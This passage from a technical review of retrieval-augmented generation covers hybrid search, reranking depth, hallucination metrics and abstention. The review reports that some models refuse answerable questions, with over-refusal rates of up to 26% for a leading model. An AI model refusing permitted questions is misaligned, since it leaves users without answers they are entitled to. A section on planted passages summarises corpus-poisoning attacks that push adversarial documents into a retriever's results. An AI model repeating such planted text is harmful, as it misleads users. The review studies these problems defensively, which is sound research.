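| FiQA (finance questions) | 0.236 | 0.385 | 0.367 | 0.409 | 15% / 23% |
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.357 | 0.355 | 18% / 33% |
| TREC-COVID (biomedical) | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.801 | 0.717 | 14% / 72% |
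| ArguAna (counter-arguments) | 0.414 | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.603 | 19% / 22% |
| SciDocs (citations) | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.207 | 21% / 26% |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 0.789 | 0.888 | 0.870 | 0.900 | 8% / 12% |

Adding BM25 still helped on average, but usually by only one to three hundredths of a point, and it worsened the ranking for a sizeable minority of queries. The large gain on TREC-COVID was measured on only 50 queries. Some of these datasets also test tasks very different from RAG. In Quora, for example, a relevant document is another wording of the same question, which provides no evidence for an answer.

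RRF did worse than the dense retriever alone on five of the seven datasets. It did better only on NFCorpus and TREC-COVID, where BM25 and the dense retriever were about equally good. Standard RRF gives both lists the same weight, so a much weaker BM25 worsens a good dense ranking. Chauhan and Agarwal closed between 25% and 73% of the gap on those five datasets by giving RRF the same 70/30 weights as interpolation. The rest presumably comes from the score differences that RRF ignores. In September 2026, the documentation for Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and LangChain, all common tools for building RAG systems, recommended RRF or offered no other method. The search engine OpenSearch averages normalised scores by default, and the vector database Weaviate switched from ranks to scores after its own tests.

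On some datasets, BM25 adds less when the embedding model is better. On the finance questions, which are probably the closest of the seven to ordinary RAG use, interpolation raised NDCG by 0.024 with BGE-small but by only 0.002 (from 0.467 to 0.469) with Qwen3-Embedding, the newest model in the study. RRF lowered the Qwen3 score to 0.389. On ArguAna, even interpolation lowered the Qwen3 score, from 0.674 to 0.638.

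That version of Qwen3 has 0.6 billion parameters, while *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) included models with 8 billion. All five dense retrievers that paper merged with BM25 improved modestly, and the weaker ones gained proportionally more. *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* (2026) found that the best mix on all five Dutch datasets combined BM25 with the small Qwen3 model, and that equal weights were a reasonable default for a new dataset. Adding a third retriever, a low-compute embedding model that ignores a word's context, did not improve the mix.

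The clearest failures of combined retrieval come from BRIGHT, a benchmark of 1,398 hard queries, many of them long posts from question-and-answer sites, where matching a query to a document takes some reasoning. BM25 alone scores 0.145. In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026) merged BM25 with each of seven dense retrievers at equal weights. SFR-Mistral, a mid-ranking retriever, rose from 0.183 to 0.231. But GTE-Qwen2 fell from 0.233 to 0.213, and ReasonIR, which was trained for this kind of query, fell from 0.241 to 0.212. The team recommends adding BM25 only to retrievers that score below about 0.20 on BRIGHT.

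The equal weights may be partly to blame. On ArguAna, merging with equal weights lowered BGE-small's score from 0.595 to 0.572, while giving the dense retriever a weight of 0.7 raised it to 0.603. The wording of the queries also matters. When GPT-4 expanded the BRIGHT queries with its own reasoning, BM25's score rose to 0.270, higher than all but two of the 13 dense retrievers scored with the same expanded queries. BM25 could therefore still be worth adding in systems that rewrite the query before searching, but Abdallah and colleagues tested merging only with the original queries.

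### Which queries gain and which lose

The usual argument for hybrid retrieval is that some queries need BM25. Chauhan and Agarwal measured how common these queries are in seven datasets, using BGE-small as the dense retriever. In any dataset, at most 7% of queries had a relevant document in BM25's top ten but none in the dense retriever's. The reverse was true for up to 23%. None of the datasets concentrates on rare names or reference numbers, so a corpus of contracts or product manuals may well produce more queries that need BM25.

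Even on the queries that only BM25 covered, interpolation ranked the relevant documents lower than BM25 had in 87–95% of cases, because a weight of 0.3 often isn't enough to lift a document that the dense retriever has missed. The hybrid is still no worse than the dense retriever alone on these queries, since the dense retriever found nothing relevant.

Most of the changes, good and bad, were in the order of the results. Interpolation lowered top-ten recall on only 1–7% of queries, and it removed every relevant document from the top ten on 77 of the study's 13,727 queries. These changes therefore matter mainly when the prompt has room for only a few passages.

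Ideally a system would merge results only for the queries where merging helps. Even choosing the better of BM25 and the dense retriever for each query, without ever merging, would give an average NDCG 0.02 to 0.05 higher than interpolation. But it is hard to tell in advance which queries should skip merging. Chauhan and Agarwal trained a classifier to pick the queries that should use the dense retriever alone, based on 17 features such as query length and the gap between the top two scores. On datasets it had not trained on, the classifier never did better than merging for every query. A confident top score from the dense retriever predicted that merging would do harm on one dataset, but that it was safe on others.

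Retrieval scores are also a poor signal for when to abstain. Abdallah and colleagues tested whether the top document's score predicted whether a search had put a relevant document in the top ten. With BM25, a successful search had a higher top score than a failed one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Every dense retriever did slightly worse. A RAG system that declines whenever its top score is low would refuse many questions it could have answered and try to answer many it couldn't.

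### How many candidates to rerank

Giving the reranker more passages can recover relevant ones that the search ranked low, but it also creates more chances for mistakes. Suppose a reranker wrongly gives a top score to 1% of irrelevant passages. It will usually make no such mistake with 20 candidates, but it will make about ten with 1,000, enough to fill the prompt.

In *Drowning in Documents*, Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) used the best rerankers of the time to rescore documents found by strong dense retrievers. Rescoring more documents helped at first, but the gains shrank, and past some point it could make the results worse.

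Later work suggests that the best depth varies a lot from query to query. Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, reranked up to 1,000 candidates for each of 1,000 web queries and had a language model label the results. Reranking more candidates generally helped for "who sings the song 8675 jenny", but for "where is the clackamas county fair held?" it did not consistently help and sometimes hurt. Stopping at the best depth for each query would have raised the average score by more than 7% while rescoring a fifth as many passages. The researchers picked each depth after seeing the labels, so no real system could match that result, and some of the gain is probably due to chance in the labelling.

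The best reranking depth also depends on the quality of the first search. With candidates from SPLADE, the learned lexical retriever, it averaged about 20, and Huo and colleagues conclude that 20 is usually enough when the first search is good. BM25's candidates needed deeper reranking. Using a language model to rate the first ten results gave a usable estimate of how deep to go, and cut the average depth for BM25 from 1,000 to 331 with no loss of quality. Standard methods of predicting search quality were much less useful for this.

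More capable rerankers seem to handle long lists better. *BRIGHT+* (2025), which used a cleaned-up version of BRIGHT, found that MiniLM, a small reranker, made little difference with 10 candidates and worsened results with 100. On the original BRIGHT, Apparaju and Gupta (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rank all the candidates together. NDCG rose from about 0.33 with 10 candidates to 0.40 with 100, and was still rising at the last step. Their first search used BM25, so many relevant documents probably ranked lower than they would have with a stronger retriever. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.412 but cost $0.17 per query, about three times as much as Flash.

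Other tests put the useful limit at various points:

- In a search over page images, *RidgeRank* (2026) made most of its gains within the first 20 candidates. An existing reranker from the Qwen3 family barely improved on the original ranking at any depth up to 100.
- With an AI agent that searches repeatedly, *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) found that results levelled off or declined beyond 30 documents on one set of questions and 40 on another. Unlike the other tests, this one scored the agent's final output.
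- In recommending papers to cite, *Public Profile Matters* (2026) found a peak at around 300 candidates on its larger datasets.

No single depth suits all of these, so a builder has to measure it with the actual search and reranker.

A reranker can also make retrieval worse at a moderate depth if the documents it scores highly aren't the kind the task requires. Chauhan and Agarwal used a recent cross-encoder to rerank the top 30 documents from BGE-small. On ArguAna, where the right document argues against the query, NDCG fell from 0.595 to 0.479. It rose from 0.385 to 0.426 on the finance questions and from 0.666 to 0.808 on TREC-COVID. With reranking in place, merging in BM25 results beforehand added little on most datasets.

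### Planted passages

An attacker who can add documents to a corpus, for instance by publishing a web page, may try to get a false passage into the prompt. An answer that repeats the passage is supported by the retrieved text but wrong, so making the model more faithful to that text doesn't prevent the error. Hybrid retrieval might make the attack harder, because a planted passage would have to rank well in two different search methods.

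In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) found that combining dense retrieval with BM25 blocked one kind of attack that uses planted documents. Thornton tuned 50 pairs of documents to an embedding model and tested them against a corpus of 67,941 posts from a computer-security forum. With dense retrieval alone, both documents in a pair reached the top five in 38% of the attacks. With the hybrid, no pair did at any of the three weightings tested. When Thornton also tuned the documents to BM25, 20–44% of the attacks got past the hybrid. That test used a sample of only 2,000 posts, where a planted document has less competition, so its results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

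On a sample of Wikipedia articles, hybrid retrieval made no difference, and both planted documents reached the top five every time. Thornton counts those attacks as failures only because the documents were also retrieved for harmless queries, which would make them easier to notice.

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who knows the question in advance and writes passages to match it. They planted five passages per question, about 0.1% of the corpus. At least one reached the hybrid retriever's top ten for every SciFact question and 91% of NFCorpus questions. BM25 alone was no worse, at 100% and 88%. The hybrid's semantic half used latent semantic analysis, which is much older than neural embeddings. But planted passages also got through for nearly every question when BGE-small, a neural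 embedding model, was used alone, so a hybrid built on it would probably not have done much better.

Merging thus seems to stop passages that exploit the quirks of one retriever, but not passages that match the question in both words and meaning. Germain's article about hot-dog-eating journalists probably matched in both ways, since it was an ordinary page on exactly the subject people then asked about. Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting passages that overlapped too much with the query. This could keep planted passages out, but it risked removing many useful ones too. Without such a filter, about 55% of the questions in each dataset had both a planted passage and a relevant one in the hybrid's top ten, so the language model would have to choose between them.

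## How unsupported answers are counted

Retrieval tests evaluate only the ranked list of passages. To find out whether a better list leads to fewer unsupported answers, researchers have to check which claims in each answer the passages support. They do this in several ways, and the choice of method can change the reported rate of unsupported answers by tens of percentage points.

### People, judge models and claim checks

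The most direct method is for people to compare each answer with its passages. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how trained assessors did this for 45 systems entered in the track. They graded each sentence as fully, partly or not supported by the first passage it cited. A sentence without a citation counted as unsupported. Because the work was slow, the assessors covered only 36 questions (about 11,000 sentence-passage pairs) and ignored every citation after the first. A sentence supported only by its second citation would therefore have received a poor grade.

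An LLM judge does the same job by following a written instruction. Thakur and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same sentences and passages, one pair at a time. Other judges read the whole answer and mark any unsupported words, and an answer with even one mark counts as hallucinated.

A third method splits the answer into claims and checks whether the passages entail each one. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) split answers with fixed rules and asked a model whether the source supported each claim. A claim passed if the model gave "yes" at least as much probability as "no". They compared the results with RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people had marked the unsupported words. The check caught 86% of the claims that people had marked, but it flagged 2,584 claims in total, more than twice the 1,206 that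 people had marked.

RAGAS and DeepEval are ready-made tools that use a judge model to produce several scores. RAGAS defines faithfulness as the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support, but DeepEval counts a claim as faithful unless the passages contradict it. Both tools also score how well the answer addresses the question and how good the passages are. Some studies average these scores into one composite, which can rise without any change in faithfulness.

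### One answer, several scores

One of the answers that Mulakkayala and colleagues checked included the sentence "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source gave the possible sentence but not the date of the arrest. The score depends on how the sentence is split and what counts as an error:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Any unsupported claim makes the answer unsupported | Unsupported |
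| Claim check, sentence kept whole | 0 of 1 supported: 0 |
| Claim check, sentence split in two | 1 of 2 supported: 0.5 |
| Three-level grade for the sentence | Partly supported: 0.5 |
| Only contradictions count as errors | 2 of 2 not contradicted: 1 |

The study's rules kept the sentence whole, and the model gave it a support score of 0.00. Adding another supported claim to the answer would raise the 0.5 to 0.67 without removing the invented date.

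When one unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer, longer answers fail more often. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, 14% of three-claim answers and 40% of ten-claim answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. Longer answers can also have a larger share of unsupported claims. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* had a model answer 50 questions under different length instructions, keeping the passages for each question the same. Average faithfulness was 0.82 when the model was asked for one short sentence and 0.64 when it was asked for a detailed answer. If better search gives a model more to write about, its answers may get longer, and its faithfulness score could fall as a result.

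Evaluators also have to choose whether to count sentences without citations. In the TREC evaluation, one score averages support over only the sentences with citations, and another averages it over all sentences. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one sentence without a citation scores 0.75 on the first and 0.5 on the second. One submitted system scored 0.70 and 0.45.

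### How far judges disagree

Mulakkayala and colleagues took 916 answers that a detector had flagged and tried three repairs: deleting the unsupported claims, replacing them with source text, or rewriting them. Three judge models then labelled the results using the same prompt. Qwen-2.5-32B labelled 65.2% of the rewritten answers hallucinatory, Llama-3.1-70B 70.5% and Gemma-2-27B 97.7%. Rewriting reduced the hallucination rate by 28 percentage points according to Qwen's labels and by 1.5 points according to Gemma's.

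Deletion reduced hallucination most and rewriting least under all three judges. But deletion removed over a third of the text, so part of its advantage came from shortening the answers. The judges were also much stricter than human annotators, who had found nothing wrong with 176 of the answers before any repair. Qwen's verdict matched theirs on 26% of these and Gemma's on 2%. The detector had already misjudged all 176, so they were unusually hard cases, and newer models may well outperform these judges, which date from 2024.

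More recent judges disagree too. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 was the main judge, and Claude Opus 4.7 rescored 220 of its answers. The two agreed on whether an answer scored above or below the midpoint in 78% of cases. That sounds high, but both judges gave most answers high scores, so they would have agreed on about 66% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

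κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The team reports that its main systems ranked in the same order when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.1, but that check covered only two configurations with 40 answers each. The order did not hold among 12 configurations that differed little. When two model judges compared these configurations' answers in pairs, 79% of the verdicts were ties, and the resulting ranking correlated negatively with the RAGAS ranking (−0.36).

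Human labels are also imperfect. In the TREC evaluation, assessors working from scratch gave the same grade as GPT-4o for 56% of the pairs. They graded 35% of the pairs as unsupported, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. Thakur and colleagues then had another person regrade 537 of the disagreements. When the original assessor had worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. Some assessors had missed a statement in the middle of a passage or had apparently relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as giving partial credit to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme. Llama-3.1-405B also tended to agree with GPT-4o, but this is weaker evidence because language models may share the same errors.

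People and GPT-4o agreed much better on how the systems ranked. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was above 0.79, meaning that they put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern a year later with the open model GPT-OSS 120B, which agreed strongly with people on the ranking of systems but less closely on single questions.

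A simple model explains why rankings can survive when the rates do not. Let r be the true share of unsupported answers, a the share of those that the judge catches, and b the share of supported answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

r × a + (1 − r) × b

If a judge flags 90% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 20% of supported ones, a real fall in unsupported answers from 20% to 10% appears as a fall from 34% to 27%. The direction is right, but the reduction looks smaller, both in percentage points and in proportion. The direction is only reliable if the judge has the same error rates on both systems. If one system writes longer answers and the judge wrongly flags those more often, the results can show a difference where there is none.

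### A high score with no passages

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) used DeepEval to score answers to 250 biomedical questions. Average faithfulness ranged from 0.893 to 0.902 across five search methods and was 0.978 with no passages.

DeepEval looks for contradictions between an answer and the retrieved passages, so it could find none when the model had no passages. The model had not become more reliable, and its score for addressing the question fell to 0.287, compared with at least 0.658 for every search method. Under the RAGAS definition, any factual claim made without passages would count as unsupported.

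The same problem could affect comparisons between search methods. Irrelevant passages rarely contradict an answer, even a wrong one that a relevant passage could contradict. A faithfulness score that only counts contradictions may be higher when retrieval is worse, so it needs to be read alongside a measure of whether the answer was useful.

### Abstentions

How a study scores abstentions can reverse its ranking of systems. To rank their three commercial products, do Rosario and colleagues used two measures, the share of correct answers and a score that subtracts points for errors. The last column below applies a heavier penalty for errors to their published rates.

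| Product | Correct answers | Score, penalty of 4 | Score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Gemini almost never declined to answer, so it ranks first when abstentions and errors both score zero. It falls to second with a penalty of 4 per error and to last with a penalty of 9. At a penalty of 4, the gap between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai is within sampling error. A true answer also counts as an error if the documents did not contain it. Without that rule, OpenAI's lead over Gemini at a penalty of 4 shrinks from 0.07 to about 0.02.

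A system that refuses every question has a perfect hallucination rate, but it scores 0 on a metric that penalizes errors. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) gives this as a reason to use such a metric, since a system can't gain by refusing to answer.

What counts as declining is not always clear. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark with 300 unanswerable questions, Command A declined 69.7% of them and Qwen3.5 declined 35.1%. On most of the rest, Qwen3.5 replied that the question rested on a false premise. Counting those replies as abstentions would raise its rate to at least 67%, close to Command A's rate under the stricter count.

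A study may also misjudge which questions the model should have declined. A common shortcut is to treat the retrieved passages as insufficient if they include none of the documents labelled relevant in advance. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this shortcut on 858 questions from conversations. When the search used BM25 on the latest question alone, a judge model found the answer in 28% of the passage sets treated as insufficient. When a hybrid search also expanded the query, it found the answer in 72%.

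One question was why glucose meters detect only glucose, and the search found a passage about the enzyme responsible. The benchmark had labelled that passage not relevant, so under the shortcut a correct answer counts as an error and a refusal counts as correct. To check the judge, Kochergin and Konovalov had a small model answer questions from such passages. It got 62–67% right, compared with 1% without passages. The shortcut can therefore make a system with better search appear to give more unsupported answers.

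### Questions to ask of a reported reduction

- Who labelled the answers, and had they already seen another label? In the TREC evaluation, agreement between people and GPT-4o was 72% when the assessors could see its grade first, compared with 56% when they could not. The two groups graded different questions, but some of the increase probably came from deferring to the model.
- How many items did the study label? If 10% of answers are unsupported, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points with 50 questions and 2 points with 1,000. Small subsets are worse. On Do Rosario and colleagues' 18 unanswerable questions, OpenAI's rate of answering was 22%, with an interval from 13% to 35%. Even that is too narrow, because it treats three repeats of each question as separate evidence.
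- How did the study score abstentions? *DeclineCraft* reports two separate rates: how often a model declines the unanswerable questions and how often it attempts the answerable ones. A model that simply declines more often gains on the first and loses on the second.
- Did the judge also write the answers? GPT-4o-mini did both in Bal and Puhan's test, and GPT-5.1 did in most of *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*. A model that misreads a passage while writing may misread it again while judging. If one model writes the answers for every system in a comparison, any preference for its own style should partly cancel out. Do Rosario and colleagues used judges from three companies instead, and in trial runs the OpenAI judge cast the deciding vote for an OpenAI product in only 1 of 544 gradings. Those judges had a reference answer to compare against, which leaves less room for favouritism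 than a judgement about support.

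## Missing evidence and evidence the model does not use

A model can give an unsupported answer because the retrieved passages lack the answer, or because it misuses passages that contain it. Better search directly fixes only the first problem. How much it reduces hallucination therefore depends on how often models go wrong in each situation.

In the earlier formula, u₁ is the rate of unsupported answers with sufficient context, u₀ is the rate without it, and s, the share of questions with sufficient context, determines the weight of each rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that better search raises s from 60% to 80% while u₁ stays at 15%.

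| Behaviour when context is insufficient | u₀ | Rate at s = 60% | Rate at s = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often guesses | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Mostly declines | 5% | 11% | 13% |

The rate falls only if u₀ is larger than u₁, so it rises for the model that mostly declines to answer. Both u₀ and u₁ can also change with the passages supplied.

### Error rates with and without sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how models behave in each situation. They call context sufficient if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", a passage stating that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because it could mean Paris, Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient. The definition doesn't require knowing the true answer, so a system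 can apply it before answering. A passage with a false answer can therefore also be sufficient.

To label questions in bulk, the team gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult questions. Checking whether the true answer appeared in the text matched them on 81%, and that check requires knowing the answer already.

The team then applied this rater to three sets of questions. FreshQA has questions whose answers change over time, along with web pages that people picked to support the answers. Of its questions, 77% had sufficient context. Each Musique question combines two to four simple questions, and 45% had sufficient context. HotpotQA also has questions that need several documents, and a dense retriever supplied five passages for each question.

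Models declined less often once they had passages. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is desirable, because retrieval is meant to let models answer more questions. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where a model without documents has good reason to decline. But models also answered when the passages were insufficient. The table gives the results for the 115 questions labelled by people.

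| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Declined, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 37% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 15% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 40% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17% | 19% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 35% | 56% |

If these rates stayed fixed, raising s by 20 percentage points would cut Claude's rate of wrong answers by about 7 points and GPT-4o's by about half a point. The benefit of better search can therefore depend heavily on the model. These are rough estimates, since GPT-4o's percentages are based on only eight wrong answers in each group.

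The five models gave 122 wrong answers, 46 of them (38%) despite having sufficient context. That share is close to the third of errors that Leung and colleagues' program assigned to generation, though both shares depend heavily on how good the search was.

These figures count only false answers. If the context is insufficient, a true answer is also unsupported in the sense used here, so every answer the model gives counts as unsupported. This raises u₀ from 15% to 38% for GPT-4o and from 37% to 46% for Claude. Better search then looks more useful, because it also turns true but unsupported answers into supported ones.

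On the larger datasets, the leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, or had an even chance of guessing a yes-or-no question correctly. Sometimes the passages supplied part of the answer and the model filled in the rest, and sometimes the rater had mislabelled the context. *CLADE* (2026) points out that labelling context only as sufficient or insufficient does not distinguish passages that narrow down the answer from passages that don't help.

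Joren and colleagues also tested a system that declines to answer when a score falls below a threshold. The score combines a smaller rater's label of whether the context is sufficient with the model's own estimate that its answer is correct. Among the questions answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The sufficiency label added nothing for Gemma on Musique, where the model was rarely right. The team chose not to decline every question with insufficient context because that would lose the correct answers models give to some of them, but a builder who wants only supported answers might accept that loss.

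Training a model to decline questions worked badly. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples and replaced the answer with "I don't know" in a fifth of them. On Musique, the share of questions it declined fell from 12% to 1–2%, and wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%.

### Later tests of when models decline

The main models in that study date from May to August 2024. The closest retest from 2026 covers only small models. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested 12 models of up to 32 billion parameters, with instructions to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient documents, and some refused up to 29.7% of 300 questions with sufficient documents. These results are relevant to companies that run small models on their own machines, but they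 are weak evidence about the leading models.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which supplies the documents itself to test only the model, included larger models. Many invented plausible content when the evidence was insufficient. Most declined to answer when a passage had been cut off before the answer, but they often made something up if the question was ambiguous and general knowledge seemed to answer it. Models also declined when they should have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate of such refusals in the test, at 26%, compared with 12% for a large Qwen3 reasoning model. A model like Claude Sonnet 4 may have a low u₀ partly because it declines too readily.

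Instructions can greatly lower u₀ when the passages are plainly irrelevant. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) told a model to answer only from its context and gave it three true but off-topic passages. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it had answered 84% of the questions correctly without any passages.

According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Setiawan found that telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a way to test this, which replaces the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and counts declining to answer as the right response. But the altered passage is still sufficient context by Joren and colleagues' definition, so failures on this kind of test are more a problem of false answers than of unsupported ones.

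### Do models override good evidence?

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, argue that hallucination comes less from poor retrieval than from how models use what the search has found. They split 1,500 medical questions into 11,007 smaller ones, called facets, and retrieved five passages for each. GPT-4o mini, Llama-3-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all fairly old models, then answered every facet in three modes:

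- strict, using only the passages and giving no answer if they don't support one
- soft, using the passages and general knowledge
- with no passages at all

The pattern of successes and failures across the modes puts each facet into one of five categories.

| Category | Pattern | Share of medical facets |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The search finds nothing relevant, and strict mode gives no answer | 7.0% |
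| Misalignment | The passages are on topic but contradict or don't support the answer | 7.5% |
| Overridden | The search finds relevant passages; strict mode fails but another mode succeeds | 28.4% |
| Helpful | Strict mode succeeds, and the model fails without passages | 38.1% |
| Robust | All three modes give the correct answer | 19.0% |

One study concludes that models ignore good evidence four times as often as the search fails to find any. The gap was wider on HotpotQA, with 42.3% for ignored evidence and 5.8% for failed searches.

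The method doesn't support this conclusion, because missing evidence can produce the same pattern as ignored evidence. Suppose the passages are on topic but lack the needed fact. In strict mode the model correctly gives no answer, and without passages it answers from memory. The method then counts the facet as overridden, even though the passages contained no evidence for the model to override.

This seems to happen in the paper's worked example. One facet asks whether the American football player Billy Vessels won the Heisman Trophy. In strict mode the model gave no answer, and in the other two modes it correctly answered yes. The paper labels the facet as overridden, but explains the label by saying that the retrieved evidence was insufficient to fully support the answer.

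The failure category must also depend partly on how each model responds. All three models received passages from the same retriever for the same facets, so the search should have failed equally often for each, but the category holds 20.6% of facets for Gemini, 0.2% for GPT-4o mini and 0.1% for Llama. Gemini had more facets in the failure category than in the overridden category (20.6% against 12.5%), so the four-to-one ratio comes entirely from the other two models.

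The study shows that limiting a model to its passages can reduce accuracy. On a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, Gemini scored 0.176 on complex medical questions in strict mode, 0.357 in soft mode and 0.340 without passages. But soft mode allows the model to add facts from memory, so some of its gain may come from true statements that the passages don't support.

*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, has the same difficulty but acknowledges it more openly. Its corpus held a relevant passage for 96.5% of queries, but adding retrieved passages didn't improve the answers. The score fell by 0.01 with a model of 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 with one of 33 billion. The paper favours the explanation that models make too little use of good passages, but doesn't rule out that the passages had little to add. Distinguishing between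 these explanations requires first checking whether the passages contain the answer, as Joren and colleagues did.

### When the search misses the right documents

*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that retrieval is the bottleneck. The researchers generated 1,000 questions from Wikipedia sentences and used the web pages those sentences cite as the evidence. Each model received five documents, and retrieval counted as correct if the five included every document the question needed. Two judge models compared the answers with the correct ones.

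| Model | Wrong, correct retrieval | Wrong, failed retrieval | Declined, correct retrieval | Declined, failed retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 15.5% | 18.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 mini (reasoning) | 16.6% | 15.4% | 4.0% | 39.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 22.1% | 25.2% | 3.5% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 20.0% | 25.7% | 3.8% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 31.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
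| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.3% | 35.3% | 1.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 25.7% | 36.6% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.3% | 18.3% | 10.0% | 52.0% |

When retrieval failed, the share of correct answers fell sharply (from 82.7% to 55.4% for GPT-5), mostly because the models declined to answer more often. Wrong answers also rose for six of the eight models, by 9 to 11 percentage points for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-4-Scout. Do and colleagues conclude that the drop isn't due to more hallucination, which is roughly true of GPT-5 but not of every model.

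For GPT-5 mini and Llama-3.3-70B, wrong answers were 1 to 2 points more common when retrieval succeeded, though this difference may be noise. If it is real, u₁ exceeds u₀ for these models, and better search could slightly raise the rate of wrong answers while making correct answers far more common. When retrieval failed, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were wrong 15–26% of the time. The other models were wrong 31–37% of the time, except Llama-3.3-70B, which declined to answer more than half of the questions.

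Most of GPT-4.1 mini's wrong answers with correct retrieval were probably on questions with false premises, so the high error rates don't mean that models often misread good documents. A fifth of the questions rest on a false premise, such as asking which formation in Peru contains a fossil that isn't found there, and the correct response is to point this out. GPT-4.1 mini did so only 1.5% of the time with documents and 10% without. When the premise was sound and retrieval correct, it answered 96.4% of questions correctly if it already knew the answer and 87% if it did not. GPT-5 did better with documents, spotting 50.5% of false premises with them and 24% without.

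Models can also have enough context to answer a question even when retrieval fails. When retrieval failed on sound questions that models couldn't answer from memory, they still answered 40–54% correctly. Do and colleagues suggest that other documents in the corpus contained the answer or gave enough clues. This is the same labelling problem that Kochergin and Konovalov found, and it makes models look better at handling missing evidence than they are. The judges also checked whether each answer was true without considering the passages, so they counted true but unsupported answers as correct.

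Retrieval thus limits how many questions these models answer correctly, but it has less effect on how many they answer wrongly. With GPT-5, going from failed to correct retrieval raised the rate of correct answers by 27 points and lowered the rate of wrong answers by less than 3.

The same study tested a reranker from Cohere on the results of an OpenAI embedding model. On questions that needed a single fact, NDCG over the top five rose from 0.645 to 0.789, and models gave more correct answers. This is good evidence that reranking helps users get answers, but weaker evidence that it reduces hallucination, because the extra correct answers could have replaced either wrong answers or refusals. Giving GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini more documents increased both correct and wrong answers, because the models declined less often. A direct test of hybrid retrieval, described in the next section, also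 found a rise in unsupported answers.

### Distracting passages

Better search may raise u₀ because of the passages it returns when it misses the answer. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu and colleagues separated irrelevant passages into random ones and distracting ones, which are related to the question but don't contain the answer. Only the distracting passages reduced answer quality.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned this into a measure. They give a model one irrelevant passage and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect of a passage p on a question q is then

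DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

DE is the probability that the model answers when it should decline, so it is close to u₀ for a prompt with a single passage. A passage counts as a hard distractor if its DE is above 0.8 and as a weak one if its DE is below 0.2.

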